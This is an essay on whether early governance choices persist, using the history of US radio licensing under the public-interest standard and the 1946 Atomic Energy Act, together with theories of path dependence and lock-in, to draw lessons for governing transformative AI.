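# How long early rules for nuclear energy, broadcasting and the internet lasted, and what they suggest about AI

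## What it means for an early choice to last

An early governance choice is a decision about who controls a new technology, and by what standard, made before its uses and the interests around it have settled. Such a choice may fix how the technology is governed later, or it may give way as people learn what the technology is for. Four such choices that the United States made in the twentieth century are now old enough to provide some evidence. In 1934 Congress required broadcasters to hold licences and serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity", a phrase it never defined. In 1946 it put nuclear materials, plants and knowledge under a civilian commission and left private firms almost no role. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In the late 1990s the federal government began supervising the domain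 name system, the internet's central address book. It described this role as temporary and gave it up in 2016.

People who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, care about this record because today's laws and company policies would be the early choices for that technology. If early choices usually last, a mistake now could be very hard to undo, and some writers fear that the values built into AI systems could persist almost indefinitely. Later generations will get their own chance to decide if early choices are usually replaced.

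### Four layers

An early choice can last in some ways and not in others, because the text of the law, the institution that applies it, the way courts and agencies interpret it, and what people do in practice can each change separately.

A law and the agency that administers it can stay in place while the law's effect changes. Suppose a country bans drones over towns except by permit from an Air Office, which may grant one where a flight "serves the public good". In the early years the Office holds a hearing on every application and grants about twenty permits a year, mostly to fire brigades. Then a new director rules that any delivery of goods serves the public good, and replaces the hearing with a web form that approves applications within a minute. Ten years later thousands of drones cross every town. The statute is unchanged and the Air Office still exists, but a ban with rare exceptions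 has become a general permission. A law's effect can also outlast the agency. If the legislature abolished the Office and gave its files to the transport ministry, the ministry's clerks might go on refusing nearly everyone.

Real institutions behave like this too. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, begins with Britain's House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to eliminate it, but Labour governments never did so in the twentieth century. Instead, governments cut the chamber's powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. The chamber, once an assembly of aristocrats, survived the arrival of democracy and became a significant defender of civil liberties.

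### Why an early choice might hold

Early choices can last because of increasing returns, a mechanism economists worked out by studying technologies. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody starts with a preference, so the early mix is random. But each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it, and once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else chooses it too. An event as small as a dog running into the road might decide which side wins. After that, small incentives for individual drivers would not change the outcome, even though the winning side is not necessarily the better one.

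Arthur's formal model shows when one technology's lead becomes permanent. Two kinds of buyer, one inclined to technology A and one to technology B, arrive in random order. A buyer inclined to A gets *a* + *r n*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b* + *r n*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters of each, *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This buyer chooses B once *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If *a* − *b* is 10 and *r* is 1, a lead of eleven for B is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose B, so its lead keeps growing, and a subsidy that could have changed the outcome early on has to grow with it. The later published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that buyers' expectations about what others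 will choose can make lock-in worse.

A law is not a gadget, and the argument needs some work before it applies to one. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, supplied part of it: shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without a central director, and an organisation's information channels and codes resemble long-lived capital equipment. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, went further and argued that all four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns operate in politics, perhaps more strongly than in markets. They are easy to find in the drone example:

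- **Set-up costs.** The Air Office has already hired inspectors and written its procedures, and a replacement would have to start again.
- **Learning.** Officials and applicants get better at working the permit system the longer they use it.
- **Coordination.** Manufacturers and insurers design their products around the permit, which makes it more useful to everyone who holds one.
- **Expectations.** Firms that expect the system to stay invest on that assumption, and their investments help to keep it in place.

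Pierson reserves the term path dependence for processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, to mean only that history matters. Early events have a large effect in processes of Pierson's kind, as a simple example shows. An urn holds one red ball and one black, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw changes red's share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

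A rule also creates supporters. The people who benefit from it plan their careers or businesses around it and organise to keep it. Repeal would then impose a large, obvious loss on a few people and bring a small gain to many, who may not notice it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, finds that the strength of this support varies a good deal between policies. Older voters are well placed to fight cuts to Social Security, the American public pension. Cash assistance for the poor had weak and scattered supporters, who could not mount a united defence when Congress overhauled the programme in 1996. Some policies instead lead their opponents to organise, as Galvin and Hacker (2020) point out in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, so a rule does not always become safer with age.

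Legislative procedure also helps early choices last, because it contains veto points, stages where a minority or a single actor can stop a change in the law. An American bill normally has to get through committees and floor votes in two chambers, win the votes of sixty of a hundred senators to end debate, and get either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. An early statute has to pass these stages only once, and afterwards they make it hard to change. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, attributes the difficulty of abolishing American programmes to the number of veto points. According to the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose account Hacker summarises, laws are also more stable when the actors who must agree are further apart ideologically and when each is more united. Legislators who expect their rivals to take office may deliberately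 write rules that nobody, including themselves, can easily change.

Court rulings can also make early choices last. Once a higher court has interpreted an unclear statute, lower courts must follow its ruling, and later judges on the same court want a special reason to depart from it. American judges are most reluctant to overturn precedents that interpret statutes, reasoning that Congress can amend the law if it disagrees. But bills can be blocked at many points, so Congress may dislike an interpretation and still fail to change it, even as judges leave the matter to Congress. Agencies have more freedom, since new commissioners can usually drop their predecessors' interpretation of an ambiguous law if they explain why.

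The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* that people are rarely trapped in a choice they know to be bad. If nobody could have known better at the time, they say, it makes little sense to call the outcome an error, and if a better option is known and feasible, somebody can usually profit by moving people to it. Pierson replies that the profit motive does little to improve institutions. No one can patent a better regulatory agency or raise venture capital for it, and politicians seldom look far enough ahead to take on the burden of a change that will benefit a successor. He quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

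The reply is persuasive about markets, but a government can order everybody to switch at once. Pierson concedes this, giving the example of Britain's move to metric units, where the main obstacle was coordination and switching costs were low. Mahoney and Thelen go further, reading much of the recent literature as suggesting that true lock-in is rare and treating stability as something that a rule's supporters have to keep working for.

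### How a rule changes without repeal

Opponents who cannot repeal a rule have other ways to get round it. Mahoney and Thelen classify these ways using categories from earlier work by Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck.

*Drift* occurs when a rule stays as written but changed circumstances alter its effect. A minimum wage that nobody adjusts for inflation loses value every year. Drift can be an accident, but Hacker shows how it can become a strategy. A little-noticed clause in a 1974 federal law on employee benefits exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Most plans then belonged to independent insurers, who pooled risks across many firms. Employers rushed to finance their own plans to escape the states' rules. After that, they only had to block any revision of the clause.

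*Conversion* occurs when officials or courts put an unchanged rule to a new use, as the invented director did with the drone law. *Layering* means adding new rules beside an old one. For example, a legislature that is afraid to change the public pension can offer tax relief on private accounts and hope that savers gradually move to them. In terms of the four layers, drift changes only the practice, conversion changes the interpretation and through it the practice, and layering keeps the old text but adds new rules around it.

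Hacker's predictions about which of these to expect differ from Mahoney and Thelen's, although both start from similar considerations about how hard it is to change the law formally and how much discretion the people applying it have.

| Formal change | Discretion in applying the rule | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Little | Drift | Layering |
| Hard | Much | Conversion | Drift |
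| Easy | Little | Layering | Replacement |
| Easy | Much | Formal revision or repeal | Conversion |

The top two rows matter most for the United States. Mahoney and Thelen doubt that conversion can achieve much where vetoes are strong, because those who can block a new law can often block a new interpretation of an old one, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. To get the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed, Congress made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission it created deliberately weak. The commission's staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, judges read the law expansively, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A filibuster can stop a bill but not a court ruling, which favours Hacker's version wherever a statute is vague and courts are willing to reinterpret it.

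### Collingridge's dilemma

How long early rules last matters more if they are often poor. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) gives the best-known reason to think they may be. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to say what should change. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it and "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts. Changing the design and use of cars would have been simple in 1908, but nobody could foresee their effects on air quality. Later generations could easily measure the pollution but found cars very hard to change.

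Collingridge wanted people to choose options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect this side of his work, which included advice on keeping several technical options open and on managing entrenchment. The nearest equivalent in a statute is perhaps a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Croy objects that flexibility requires giving something up, and that people who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth the sacrifice. That seems right, though it is a stronger objection to Collingridge's general rule than to precautions that require little sacrifice.

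The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that industrial democracies have handled many new technologies well because the harm came by a familiar route. For example, the chemistry of a new engine's exhaust is understood even though the engine itself may not be. The article even counts civilian nuclear power as a safety success, since competent operators could build layers of protection into a fairly small number of plants. The hard cases include diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and technologies whose dangers depend on how people respond to them. Broadcasting and the internet seem to fit that description better than reactors do.

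### Lasting and being locked in

A rule that is still in force after fifty years may have lasted because nobody with much power wanted to reverse it, or because people wanted to and could not. A rule is locked in only if it is very hard to reverse, even for people who would now choose otherwise. If every party in the drone country likes the permit system, the fact that it has lasted is not evidence of lock-in.

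Attempts to change a rule give better evidence of whether it is locked in, including who made them, how much support they had, and what stopped them. A repeal that succeeds after forty years shows that the rule could be changed by then, whatever people believed beforehand. A failed attempt with broad support is a stronger sign of lock-in than decades without a challenge. The absence of challenges is ambiguous because, as Pierson notes, when power is very unequal, the weaker side may expect to lose and never try.

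The test also has to be applied to each layer separately. The text of the statute already supports the old near-ban on drones, but someone who wanted to bring it back would have to undo the director's ruling, and delivery companies have by now built their business on that ruling.

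## 1912–1943: Radio is licensed in the public interest

Congress adopted the public-interest standard for radio after an earlier licensing law had failed. It had passed that law, the Radio Act of 1912, when operators mostly used wireless telegraphy to send coded messages between ships and the shore. The Act made transmitting without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce a misdemeanour, reserved the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for government stations, and gave the Secretary little discretion. Broadcasting to the public developed almost entirely later, and by the mid-1920s hundreds of stations were operating under a law that gave nobody clear authority to stop them interfering with each other.

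### The first law fails

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to keep stations from interfering with one another anyway. He refused to renew Intercity Radio's licence because he could find no wavelength on which it would not disturb other stations. In 1923 the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled that he had to license every applicant who met the Act's requirements and could choose only the wavelength, picking the one likely to cause the least interference. Hoover took this to mean that he could at least assign wavelengths, and he went on doing so until April 1926, when a federal court in Illinois ruled against the government in its prosecution of Zenith Radio for ignoring the terms of its licence. The licence limited Zenith to two hours a week, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*.

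Hoover then asked the Attorney General what powers he still had. The reply of July 1926, reprinted in *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984), left him almost none. Stations needed a licence, but Hoover had to grant one on request. The licence named a normal wavelength, but the station could also use any other outside the government band. Hoover could not fix a station's hours, limit its power or set an expiry date for its licence.

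Hoover gave up and urged the industry to regulate itself. Stations changed frequency, moved and raised their power as they liked, and about 200 new ones came on the air. In December President Coolidge told Congress that the service had drifted into "chaos". The text of the statute had not changed since 1912, but two rulings and a legal opinion had changed its official interpretation, and the practice that depended on Hoover's supposed powers collapsed within months.

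### Ownership of frequencies

That autumn a county court in Illinois dealt with interference in another way. The *Chicago Tribune*, which owned a station broadcasting on 302.8 metres, asked for an injunction against a rival, Oak Leaves, that had moved to within 50 kilocycles of it. According to Case Briefs Co's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money developing the station, and had an audience that knew where to find it. In November 1926 the judge agreed that prior use had given the Tribune a right that a court should protect. If other courts had followed, frequencies might have become a kind of property, with judges settling disputes between stations.

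Congress had already decided against private claims to wavelengths. The two chambers had passed different radio bills that year and could not reconcile them before the session ended in July, so they agreed on a stopgap resolution. It limited broadcasting licences to ninety days and required every applicant to sign away any claim to a wavelength. The idea predated the Oak Leaves ruling by four months, so it was not a response to that ruling, although Coolidge signed the resolution only in December. In *City of New York v. Federal Radio Commission*, the court later rejected the city's claim to a property right to run its station full time, reasoning that broadcasting was interstate commerce. It is unknown whether judges could have built a workable national system from one trial court's ruling.

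### The Radio Act of 1927

The Act that Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927 allowed private parties the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof". A broadcasting licence could last at most three years. The licensing authority could not censor broadcasts or make rules that interfered with free speech by radio, although the same section banned obscene, indecent or profane language. A station could turn away all candidates for public office, but if it let one use its microphones, it had to offer equal opportunities to the others and could not censor what any of them said. Congress wrote very little about networks and advertising, which were becoming the two main features of the industry.

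A new five-member Federal Radio Commission would grant a licence if doing so would serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The Act never defines these three nouns, and elsewhere it lists them in a different order. Kahn traces the phrase to public utility law, where officials used similar words to decide fairly concrete questions, such as whether a district needed another railway or power line. Whether a town needs more dance music is harder to settle, and the commission soon faced complaints that the phrase was too vague to be lawful. It replied in 1928 that no definition could cover every future case, that the Supreme Court had upheld equally general phrases such as "unfair methods of competition", and that judges would work out the meaning gradually.

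Congress intended the commission to hold most of its powers for only a year. They were then to pass to the Secretary of Commerce, and the commission would decide disputes and appeals. Coolidge had asked for an even weaker body that would meet only when needed. But Congress kept extending the commission's powers past the first year, until it created a permanent successor in 1934.

### What the commission did with the phrase

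In July 1928 the commission called on 164 stations to show that they deserved their licences. Sixty-two of them disappeared, and others had to accept lower power, mergers or probation. The following month the commission explained that it had compared stations with one another because there were far more would-be broadcasters than channels, and that those who gave the public least had to make way for those who gave most. A big-city station that mainly played commercial phonograph records did badly, because people could buy the records themselves.

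The commission went further in 1929, in a case involving the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company. It argued that if stations had to carry messages for anyone who paid, as telephone companies do, people with a hobby or a grievance would crowd out the good programmes. It compared a station instead to a company supplying water or electric light, which owes its duties to consumers. No speaker therefore had a right to go on the air, but listeners could expect a "well-rounded" service that included music, religion, education and news, and a fair hearing for opposing views on public questions. The Fairness Doctrine later grew out of the requirement to give opposing views a fair hearing.

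This reasoning put stations run by churches or other causes at a disadvantage. The commission held that there was not room "for every school of thought" to have its own station, and it ranked these stations, which it called propaganda stations, below general ones. Advertisers had private purposes too, but they paid for the programmes, so the commission accepted them within limits. The commission said that, if it were starting afresh, it would not give any propaganda station exclusive use of a cleared channel. But the Intercity ruling had prevented the Secretary from choosing between applicants, and some religious stations had since built up good records and loyal audiences. The commission let them stay, generally on worse frequencies or for part of the day. A court ruling on the 1912 Act therefore still affected who could broadcast after Congress had repealed the Act.

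Two appeals tested whether the government could take a station off the air for what it had broadcast. John Brinkley owned KFKB, one of the most popular stations in the country. He had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and grew rich by implanting goat glands in men who wanted to recover their virility. Three times a day he diagnosed listeners from their letters and recommended his own numbered remedies. Druggists sold these and paid a fee on each sale. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for forty-four people and told all but ten to buy his products. His hospital and the druggists' association supplied about nine tenths of the station's income that spring. The commission voted three to two against renewing the licence, and the Court of Appeals upheld the decision in 1931. The judges reasoned that there had been no censorship, because officials had examined nothing before it was broadcast,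 and that a station's past conduct was a fair guide to its future.

Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, lost his church's station in a similar way. The commission heard ninety witnesses and rejected its own examiner's recommendation to renew the licence, because Shuler had attacked the Catholic Church, made sensational broadcasts, and twice been convicted of using his radio talks to try to obstruct justice. In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), the same court held that the First Amendment prevented the government from restraining speech in advance but did not oblige it to renew the licence of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter".

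A quack and a preacher with two convictions were easy targets, and the cases do not show how judges would have treated a respectable station. But the judges read the ban on censorship as a ban only on censorship in advance, and that reasoning could apply to any broadcaster. Kahn points out that the KFKB opinion did not address the separate clause forbidding any condition that interferes with free speech. A broadcaster who needs a new licence every few months has reason to be careful even if nobody reads the scripts beforehand. The commissions seldom used their power to refuse renewal over programmes. Kahn describes the later Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as timid about doing so, and tending to rely on speeches and policy statements instead.

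### A quarter of the channels for nonprofits

Religious and educational broadcasters tried to improve their position when Congress took up a new communications bill in 1934. Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia proposed to cancel every broadcasting licence within ninety days, reallocate the frequencies, and reserve a quarter of all facilities for educational, religious, agricultural, labour, cooperative and similar nonprofit bodies. Catholic groups petitioned for the proposal. In the 15 May debate, Wagner complained that commercial stations had 98 percent of broadcasting, free of charge, while nonprofit stations had 2 percent (Congressional Record, 1934).

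Clarence Dill of Washington, who had helped write the 1927 Act, led the opposition. He counted 63 nonprofit stations against 550 or 600 others. The nonprofit stations, about one in ten, were weak, and many broadcast for only a few hours a day or a week. Dill blamed a lack of money, since a powerful station cost between $100,000 and $200,000 to build and about as much again each year to run. The amendment let nonprofit stations sell enough time to support themselves, and Dill estimated that they would have to sell 60 to 75 percent of their valuable hours to advertisers. He argued that the country would then have the same commercials under different owners. Wagner answered that covering costs was not the same as making a profit, and offered to tighten the wording.

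Dill also asked who would divide the reserved quarter between Catholics, Protestants and Jews, and between state and private universities. Wallace White of Maine, the 1927 Act's other main author, recalled that an early version had favoured the land-grant colleges (universities founded with gifts of federal land). Negotiators had dropped that preference because every other group wanted one too. White thought Congress had to either allocate the whole spectrum itself or leave all of it to the commission.

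The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. Simeon Fess of Ohio voted against it, although he had called the commercial use of the air "actually nauseating" and said he was inclined to support Wagner.

The legal obstacles to reversing the earlier choice were small. Stations had waived any claim to their frequencies, and the commission was issuing licences for only six months at a time. When Dill objected that Congress could not cancel a licence before it expired, Wagner lengthened the period in his proposal from ninety days to six months. The existing stations survived because an ordinary majority preferred to keep them, not because of a filibuster or presidential veto. The vote is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, although the industry had begun to defend itself. Fess recalled that when he had earlier proposed setting aside 15 percent of airtime for education, the stations immediately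 campaigned against it.

### The Communications Act of 1934

The bill became law on 19 June. It replaced the Radio Commission with the seven-member FCC, which also took over the regulation of telephones and telegraphs. For broadcasting, Congress mostly re-enacted the 1927 provisions. The candidates' rule became section 315 and the ban on censorship became section 326. Congress also kept the public-interest standard, still without defining it. The Benton Institute's *Reaction to Regulation* reproduces a newspaper headline reporting that industry leaders expected "No Material Shifts in Broadcasting".

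Nonprofit broadcasters got a clause in the Communications Act of 1934 requiring the FCC to study whether Congress should reserve fixed percentages of broadcasting facilities for them. The commission opened hearings in October 1934 and advised against the reservation in January 1935.

### The Supreme Court and scarcity

The FCC next made major use of the standard against the networks. In 1941 it announced it would refuse licences to stations that accepted certain terms in their network contracts, such as a promise not to carry any other network's programmes. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which ran two networks, and its rival CBS sued. They argued that the commission's job was to prevent interference, and that the rules violated their freedom of speech.

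In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the networks by five votes to two. Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion held that the commission's powers went beyond engineering and that the public-interest standard was not unconstitutionally vague. In a much-quoted passage, he compared regulating radio to controlling traffic and wrote that the Act gave the commission "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic".

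Frankfurter reasoned that if these rules violated the networks' right to free speech, then so did every refusal of a licence. But some applicants always had to be refused because radio, unlike other means of expression, "inherently is not available to all". This was why government could regulate it. Refusing a licence on public-interest grounds therefore did not deny free speech, provided that the commission did not choose between applicants by their political, economic or social views. The commission's treatment of propaganda stations in 1929 is hard to reconcile with that condition.

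Judges had already cited the shortage of frequencies as a reason for licensing, in the KFKB case and in a 1933 Supreme Court ruling. The Court now also used it to explain why broadcasters had weaker First Amendment protection than newspapers. Congress had not written this scarcity rationale into either Act, so it is part of how the Acts were interpreted. A shortage of channels means that somebody must go without, but it does not follow that officials should decide who, or by what standard. The Oak Leaves judge had allocated scarce frequencies according to who came first, and the economist Ronald Coase would attack the rationale on similar grounds in 1959. The rules before the Court dealt with business contracts, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* says the decision later became the "cornerstone" for the Fairness Doctrine and other rules about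 content.

### Who had a stake in the settlement

By the early 1940s commercial station owners had the most to lose from a change in the system. They paid nothing for their frequencies, and the commission's limits on new stations protected them from competitors. They had built businesses that depended on license renewal, though they had no legal right to it. An appeals-court opinion in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1946) quotes an earlier ruling on the "very considerable expense" of running a station and concludes that the commission needed a public-interest reason to destroy such an investment by refusing renewal.

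The networks had developed around these licences. By the end of 1938, more than half of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network. Advertisers depended on both the stations and the networks, and politicians had a rule protecting them from stations that favoured their opponents. The educational and religious broadcasters who had wanted a different system were left with few stations and little money.

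Broadcasters founded the National Association of Broadcasters in 1923 to resist paying royalties on music, and it became their lobby in Washington. It fought a version of the 1934 bill that would have cut the maximum licence from three years to one, and the final Act kept three. Within weeks of losing the network case, it published a pamphlet, *What the May 10th Supreme Court Decision Means* (1943), that attacked the ruling for giving a government agency "complete control" of radio, and it was considering a bill to rewrite the law. But the association had not opposed licensing itself. In 1934 it had argued in its bulletin that a station which did not serve the "public interest, convenience or necessity" should lose its licence.

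## 1945–1946: Congress gives atomic energy to a civilian commission

Atomic energy had no private industry in 1945, whereas hundreds of commercial radio stations already had businesses to protect when Congress wrote the Communications Act of 1934. The US Army had built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme with sites in thirteen states. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Congress had to decide who would take over the programme. The decision took from October 1945 to August 1946, and most of the argument was about how much power the armed forces would keep.

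### The War Department's bill

The government began preparing a law before it used the bomb. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up an Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic energy, and two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill for it. They wanted experts to run the field with little political interference. Their bill called for nine part-time commissioners who would serve indefinite terms, with limits on the president's power to remove them, and a full-time administrator and deputy to do the daily work. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

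May's committee at first allowed one day of hearings. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, and that the commission needed sweeping powers. Some leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. They had put up with military control of research during the war and now wanted to exchange ideas freely again, but under the bill anyone who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

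The critics also disliked how the bill distributed power. The administrator and deputy could both be military officers, and part-time commissioners seemed unlikely to keep them in check. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists, who complained that the commission would answer to no one, not even the president. They added that its own secrecy rules could hide whatever outsiders might want to criticise.

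### The scientists' campaign

Scientists travelled to Washington, met members of Congress and talked to the press. *Time*, in *The Atomic Age*, reported that a House committee had received a great many protests from them and was starting to overhaul the bill. May granted a second day of hearings on 18 October, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson argued that such strict rules would keep young people out of the field. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a procedural manoeuvre to delay the bill.

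In November the scientists formed a federation, with a small office and one secretary. By January 1946 it had grown into the Federation of American Scientists (*Scientists and public issues*, 1982). The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a trade union federation) supported the campaign. Even Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead "unless research is free and outside of control" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Atomic Energy Commission*, 2016).

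Truman withdrew his support for the bill late in 1945, after one of his assistants, John Snyder, gave him a list of its faults, including how little it did for research into peaceful uses. Meanwhile, Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, had become chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, whose members spent much of November and December learning physics from the scientists.

The scientists' main opponent was a government department, whereas the nonprofit broadcasters of 1934 had faced an already organised industry. The department lost its strongest ally when the president changed sides. The scientists also understood the technology far better than the legislators they were trying to persuade.

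### What "civilian" and "military" meant

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December and exaggerated the dispute by presenting it as a choice between civilian and military control. The May–Johnson bill would also have moved atomic energy from the Army to a commission. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, policymakers had expected a largely civilian commission to take over after the war, and Groves at first thought this would happen soon.

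The two sides disagreed about whether military officers could hold the top posts, how freely scientists could publish, and who would keep the bombs. The final Act was closer to McMahon's bill on the role of officers than on scientists' freedom to publish.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
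| Military officers | Could be commissioners, administrator or deputy | No special permission to serve | One runs the division for weapons |
| Scientific information | Strict control, long prison terms | Free circulation of basic science | Strict control, with death as the maximum penalty |

Groves objected to McMahon's bill because it had weak security rules and gave the military little role. He also thought a full-time commission would attract less eminent people, and he wanted the armed forces, not civilians, to hold the weapons.

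Even in the final law, "civilian" described a person's current job more than their background. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* bars commissioners from any other employment, which rules out serving officers, but it never calls the commissioners civilians. Lewis Strauss, one of the first five commissioners, had been a rear admiral. The act also requires the head of the commission's Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces.

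### Spies and the final votes

On 16 February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk, had defected in Canada, and Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. At a closed meeting of McMahon's committee, Groves revealed that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. McMahon's first version of the bill had allowed scientists to circulate basic scientific information freely. After the meeting, conservative members rewrote the section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* compares the drafts and finds that the provision for free circulation was gone by August.

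Groves also persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment giving the armed forces a formal role. The resulting Military Liaison Committee could advise the commission and challenge its decisions, but not overrule it.

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, without opposition. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, after adding a seat on the commission for a military representative. *Time* reported that senators led by Vandenberg rejected the military seat when the two chambers met to settle their differences, and that the House gave way. Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for ninety minutes at that conference in defence of the Senate's strict limits on patents. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* quotes Byron Miller, who helped to write the law, as saying that Millikin supported the limits because they would protect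 secrecy and because taxpayers had paid for the whole field. Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

### What the Act provided

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. After an initial two-year period, they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission ran the weapons programme, paid for research, and set the safety standards for the technology it was promoting.

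Congress made the commission the owner of all "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that produced such material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract. They could still own uranium ore, but generally needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

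The commission could license firms to use atomic energy, but only after reporting to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects and waiting ninety days while Congress was in session. It could not license any activity that produced fissionable material, except in small research facilities or the commission's own plants. A reactor running on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so a company could not own a power station that used one. The commission could sell surplus energy from its own plants to utilities.

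The patent rules left private inventors little to sell. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and promised to compensate their owners. If an invention was essential to peaceful uses, the commission could require its owner to let licensed firms use it for a reasonable fee, and courts could not order those firms to stop using it.

Restricted Data covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. The definition applied no matter who produced the information, so a physicist working alone, with no government money, could write down something that was secret from the start. Commentators later called such information "born secret". The criminal penalties applied only to people who meant to injure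 the United States or help a foreign nation, or who had reason to believe that the information would be used in those ways. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence.

The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives a more convincing account, in which the scientists won civilian management but late changes defeated some of their aims on openness. The scientists had objected to a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, but the final law allowed execution.

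The armed forces could still challenge the commission's decisions. The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military applications. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could ask the president to settle it.

The commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could direct it to hand weapons or fissionable material over to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required. The President and the Bomb points out that this clause deals with who holds the weapons, though people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch them. Presidents could therefore easily reverse civilian custody without a new law, and from Eisenhower onward they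 moved nearly all the weapons to the military.

Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and both chambers had to send it every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy. This gave one committee unusual power over legislation. Its members could put the same bill before both chambers if they were united, or block a proposal they opposed even if it had support elsewhere.

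### Why the ban on sharing cut off Britain

British and Canadian scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and their governments expected to keep exchanging information with the United States after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had made agreements at Quebec in 1943 and Hyde Park in 1944. But the Senate had never seen the Quebec agreement, which was an executive agreement, and the American copy of the Hyde Park agreement had gone missing among Roosevelt's files.

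The Act prohibited exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against destructive uses existed. It made no exception for allies. The Act classed weapons information as Restricted Data, and anyone who disclosed it to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison. The commission could not supply fissionable material to foreign governments.

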